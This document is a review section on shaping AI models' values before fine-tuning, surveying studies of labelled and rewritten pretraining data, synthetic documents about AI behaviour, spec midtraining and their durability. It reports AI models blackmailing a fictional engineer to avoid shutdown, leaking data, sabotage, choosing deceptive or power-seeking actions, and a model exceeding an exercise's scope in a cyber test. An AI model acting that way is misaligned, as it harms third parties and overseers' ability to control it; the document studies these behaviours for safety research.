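In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tried reinforcement learning much earlier than usual. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained these copies on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers and the right format.

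The saved copies could not reliably follow an instruction to answer a question, so the researchers tested them with eight worked examples in the prompt. After reinforcement learning, the models no longer needed examples. The GSM8K score of the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens rose from about 2% to about 18%. It had learned to respond to a mathematics question given without examples, which is a narrow form of instruction-following, and it did not imitate any written solutions during this training.

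The method was unreliable that early, since some runs on copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens into pretraining failed to improve. The pretraining text also included FLAN, so the model had seen examples of instructions. Reinforcement learning left scores on six tests outside mathematics almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Bansal and colleagues did not return the trained copies to pretraining, so their results show how soon reinforcement learning can start to work, but not what would happen if it were used throughout pretraining.

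Other researchers have made reinforcement learning part of pretraining, but with different goals. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) measures next-token prediction and reasoning. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used a finished assistant to judge how a model continued ordinary documents, and they measured the quality, accuracy and safety of the text. A model could do well on all of these measures and still continue writing a request instead of carrying it out.

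## Teaching values and norms before fine-tuning

Several groups have tried to teach a model norms, such as when to refuse a request, before post-training. They label or rewrite the training text, or add documents about how an AI should behave. As with instruction data, the questions are whether this adds anything to ordinary post-training and whether the effect lasts.

### Marking text as good or bad

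Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept objectionable text in the pretraining data but labelled it. A program scored every sentence, or every line of code. It put one marker before segments that scored above a threshold and a different marker before the rest. The model learned to predict the markers along with the text:

L = −Σ log π(cᵢ, xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁)

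Here xᵢ is a sentence or line, and cᵢ marks it as "good" or "bad". To generate text, the software starts with the "good" marker, and the model continues as good text usually does. The model can therefore learn facts and vocabulary from an abusive forum post without becoming likely to write one.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They had three separate goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following a style guide for Python code. A classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the output of an ordinary model 0.0141 and the output of a model trained with markers 0.0011. The markers did not make the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage, but they lowered its scores on programming problems. Discarding the low-scoring documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability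 more than the markers did on two of the three tasks.

Korbak and colleagues compared markers throughout pretraining with markers added late. Some models had markers only in the last half or last tenth of their data, after ordinary pretraining on the rest. Detections of personal information per character were 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. The researchers also had a version of InstructGPT write prompts to draw out personal information and improve them over ten rounds. The model with markers throughout did as badly after ten rounds as a model with late markers did after one, but it was still not safe, because its score kept getting worse with each round.

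The model trained with markers throughout had also seen two to ten times as much labelled text, so the models differed in more than timing. Feng and colleagues' later experiments on forgetting are cleaner because they compared equal amounts of data. The programs that labelled the training data also graded the results, so an insult that the classifier missed in training would have gone unnoticed in the test. The comparison also leaves out RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but excluded it because they could not get competitive results.

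### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with rewriting. They scored web text from 0 to 5 for potential harm and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful passages to explain the subject responsibly. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text came to over 100 billion tokens.

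They turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. They then used these dialogues to produce articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages.

The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this material and then gave them all nearly the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a harmless dataset of school math problems, and tested them with harmful requests.

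| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| Full method, including warning tags | 8.4% |

The pretraining data made a large difference, but a test before the mathematics training would have missed most of it. Maini and colleagues describe every model's rate at that point as near zero. But they also say that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled afterwards, which implies that it started at around 10%. When they introduced the warning tags only in instruction tuning, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

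Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognize harmful subjects. The tags are also used while the model writes. A search procedure compares several candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag, which may explain part of the last drop in the table. Because this protection depends partly on software outside the model, a user who runs the model without the search would lose it.

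The experiment tested only one model size and one harmless dataset. The safer models were also trained on far more text about harm and refusal than instruction tuning could provide, so the result may be due to the amount of such text as much as its timing. As with FineInstructions, a fully trained assistant model wrote the new material, and the models still needed instruction tuning to follow requests.

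### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, often as villains. Under the persona selection model, an assistant's character draws on characters from pretraining, so changing the descriptions of AI systems should change the assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each costing about $35,000 to train.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they used a list of keywords to remove most documents about AI, which cut the pretraining data by about 9%. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and plot summaries, which made up about 1% of the data. One of these models saw documents about AIs that deceive people, gather power or resist shutdown, while the other saw documents about AIs in similar situations that choose to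 behave well, often after considering the alternative.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers had produced thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 questions. They produced none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook and served as held-out questions.

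They tested the four base models, gave each the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and tested them again with a system prompt that described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Pretraining data | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
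| Ordinary text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Documents about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices in the base model from 45% to 9%, whereas removing documents about AI reduced them only to 31%. On the held-out questions, the added documents reduced the rate from 40% to 6%. The effect persisted after post-training, when the rate was 9% with the added documents and 34% without them. The added documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, mostly because of lower scores in reasoning and mathematics, but did not change instruction-following on IFEval.

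The documents about misaligned AI did much less damage than expected, raising the base model's rate by six points on questions with matching documents and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the model trained on ordinary text, at 21% against 34%. This fits poorly with the paper's thesis that bad stories about AI make AI worse. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has clearly learned what it is, which would fit Maini and colleagues' result for models trained only on harmless text.

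Two results complicate that explanation. When the researchers added the documents about misaligned AI only in midtraining, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 42% of the time, more often than with ordinary text. The model that had read them since the start of pretraining improved sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of these documents in its training data had not changed. The researchers have no explanation for this and found no obvious mistake in their setup. They trained only one model per condition, so chance may have played a part.

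### The limits of a two-choice test

A multiple-choice question measures which action a model picks when both options are spelled out. In real work, an AI agent has to notice for itself that it could do something wrong, often in the middle of a long task. *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that its models were too small to be tested on such tasks.

The questions also have obvious answers. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. So a model can identify the good answer without being disposed to act on it. But the researchers found that models fine-tuned on harmful advice scored worse on their test, which suggests that it measures more than the ability to recognize good answers.

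The synthetic documents closely resembled the test questions, and even the held-out questions covered the same subjects, such as deception and shutdown. Midtraining on fiction with kind AI characters instead, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, helped much less. The researchers say the similarity between documents and questions may be the main reason for the difference.

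The post-training was also weak in this area, because its safety data dealt mostly with users who ask for dangerous or offensive material and hardly at all with AIs that seek power. OLMo 2 7B, a model with no special documents in its pretraining, made misaligned choices 7.7% of the time with the same system prompt, slightly better than the 9.3% in the table. OLMo 2 differs from these models in many other ways, but its score shows that ordinary training can reach the same level on this test.

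The documents also worked when they were added after pretraining. The researchers took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI. After the usual post-training and with the same system prompt, it made misaligned choices 9.4% of the time, almost the same rate as the model trained on such documents throughout. Developers can therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining, and most later work has taken this approach.

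### Explaining the reasons first

Fine-tuning examples show what an assistant should do but often leave the reason unclear. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues tried to teach the reason first. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its models to behave. The researchers had a language model write many documents discussing such a spec, trained a model on them with the ordinary next-token objective, and then fine-tuned it on example conversations.

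They first tried this on a deliberately trivial subject. They wrote two specs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The reason given for these preferences was a liking for affordable things in one spec and a liking for American things in the other. They midtrained one copy of the model on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

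The first copy then favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. The conversations were the same, so the difference must have come from the documents. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less clearly, so the fine-tuning mattered too. In terms of the persona selection model, the documents changed which character was most probable before fine-tuning, and the conversations then strengthened it.

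Li and colleagues next used a test closer to real work. A model handles a company's email, reads in the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning data contained only single chat exchanges, with no tools or emails. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

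| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either step | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its rules before it answers. Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result.

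More fine-tuning can make up for the missing documents, at least on this test. The researchers varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations for a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written-out reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did. But with the largest sets that included reasoning, Qwen3 got close to zero with or without the documents, so the test could not show any remaining difference. A developer with plenty of good conversations might gain little from the extra stage, but only a harder test could settle that.

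The content of the spec also affected the results. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

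### What the conversations contribute

Anthropic has applied similar methods to its products. In *agentic misalignment* tests like the one above, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to Claude 4's safety training, most of which was chat with no examples of agents using tools. They think the model reverted, in unfamiliar situations, to acting as its pretraining text suggested an AI would. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits their explanation.

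Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. They then gave the models a short round of general chat training. With a large and carefully made set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation and explaining its decisions. Fiction evidently helped more here than in *Alignment Pretraining*. Kutasov and colleagues' models were more capable, and their stories described a character's reasoning at length, but nobody has established which difference mattered.

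Other large improvements came from chat examples alone. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well in scenarios very similar to the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

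They then tried conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. With 3 million tokens of these, the model did as well as it had with 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests, and it did better on a broader set of alignment tests. A final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, cut the misbehaviour rate from 19% to about 1%.

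Documents and conversations seem to teach different things. When Kutasov and colleagues converted their documents into questions and answers, models trained on these recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more of it. But even a model trained on the documents answered somewhat differently when asked about its own beliefs than when asked about Claude's, so it had learned a description of the character without fully adopting it.

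Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar gap when they applied both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They listed desirable traits, produced documents about a Gemini that has them, and added chat examples in which the assistant displays them. Their early midtrained models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

The team tested the models in four situations unlike the training conversations, including five-turn exchanges in which another AI tried to provoke a lapse and therapy sessions with a simulated client who had delusions. Chat fine-tuning improved results on all four tests. Midtraining improved results on most and often added to the effect of the chat examples. Google DeepMind credits the chat fine-tuning with making the traits hold up in unfamiliar situations and calls midtraining "quite difficult". The team spent weeks without a positive result, and midtraining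 often damaged the model's other abilities. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a post-trained one seemed to help.

Chat examples had problems too. In an early attempt to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification, each example was sensible by itself, but the model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" because too few examples called for a direct answer. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data reduced such problems.

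Except in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, which did not involve an assistant, the early training supplements post-training. The models still learned to hold a conversation from chat examples, and the best results came from training on both documents and conversations. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are no substitute for good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect documents about good character to prevent cheating if the rewards favour it.

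### Whether the values survive further training

The mathematics training in *Safety Pretraining* directly tested durability, and the effects of early training lasted through it. The evidence for the later methods is weaker.

*Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned its post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, a mixture of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its low rate of misaligned choices, but all the other models kept their rates too, including those whose improvement came partly from post-training. The experiment found no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues had described. It therefore can't show that values from pretraining last longer than values from post-training, because neither weakened.

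No kind of pretraining consistently protected the models against harmful fine-tuning data. When the researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, every model became broadly misaligned. One model trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

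Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, and that models that started out better also ended up better. However, the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the improvements. Fine-tuning by a customer on invoices or chemistry questions would not reinforce them in this way.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got a much less encouraging result. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary post-training hardly touches it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. A language model graded the two models' answers to 26 questions on the treatment of animals.

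| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The large initial advantage of training on documents rather than questions and answers had almost vanished after 5,000 examples, a tiny number compared with commercial post-training. The initial gap is hard to interpret because the documents contained about 27 times as many tokens that counted towards the loss. The score of the model trained on questions and answers also rose as it learned from unrelated examples, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions in general. But the document-trained model's drop from 77% to 48% is too large to dismiss.

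Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out the conflict with *Alignment Pretraining* and suggest that the order of training explains it. They added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* added its documents to base models. *Alignment Pretraining* also used at least 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, about a hundred times as many as their 5 million. If Ji and colleagues are right, a value learned from so little text should be easy to displace. No experiment has yet varied the order and the amount separately.

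In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, models trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion for people than models trained on documents about urban density. Unlike some other effects, this difference remained after ordinary instruction tuning. The test had only 15 questions, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

### Evidence from outside the developers' tests

Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and that Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment tests. Anthropic evaluated its own models with its own tests, which its researchers also used to choose the training methods. Other kinds of tests can reveal different problems.

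The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran such a test on Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. If Mythos 5 had the training that Kutasov and colleagues describe, it did not reliably keep the model within the limits of an unfamiliar task. The incident doesn't show whether the methods helped, since nobody ran the same test on a version of the model trained without them.

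Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour across the board. From the training process alone, the report concludes only that training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The stronger conclusion also relies on experience with earlier models and on Anthropic's tests of the finished ones.

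METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

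METR based its fairly brief review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing any models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

The review doesn't contradict the developers' experiments, which measured how often models misbehaved in particular scenarios. A model whose blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, or even to zero, could still fail seriously in situations that no one has tested. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, and say that Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.
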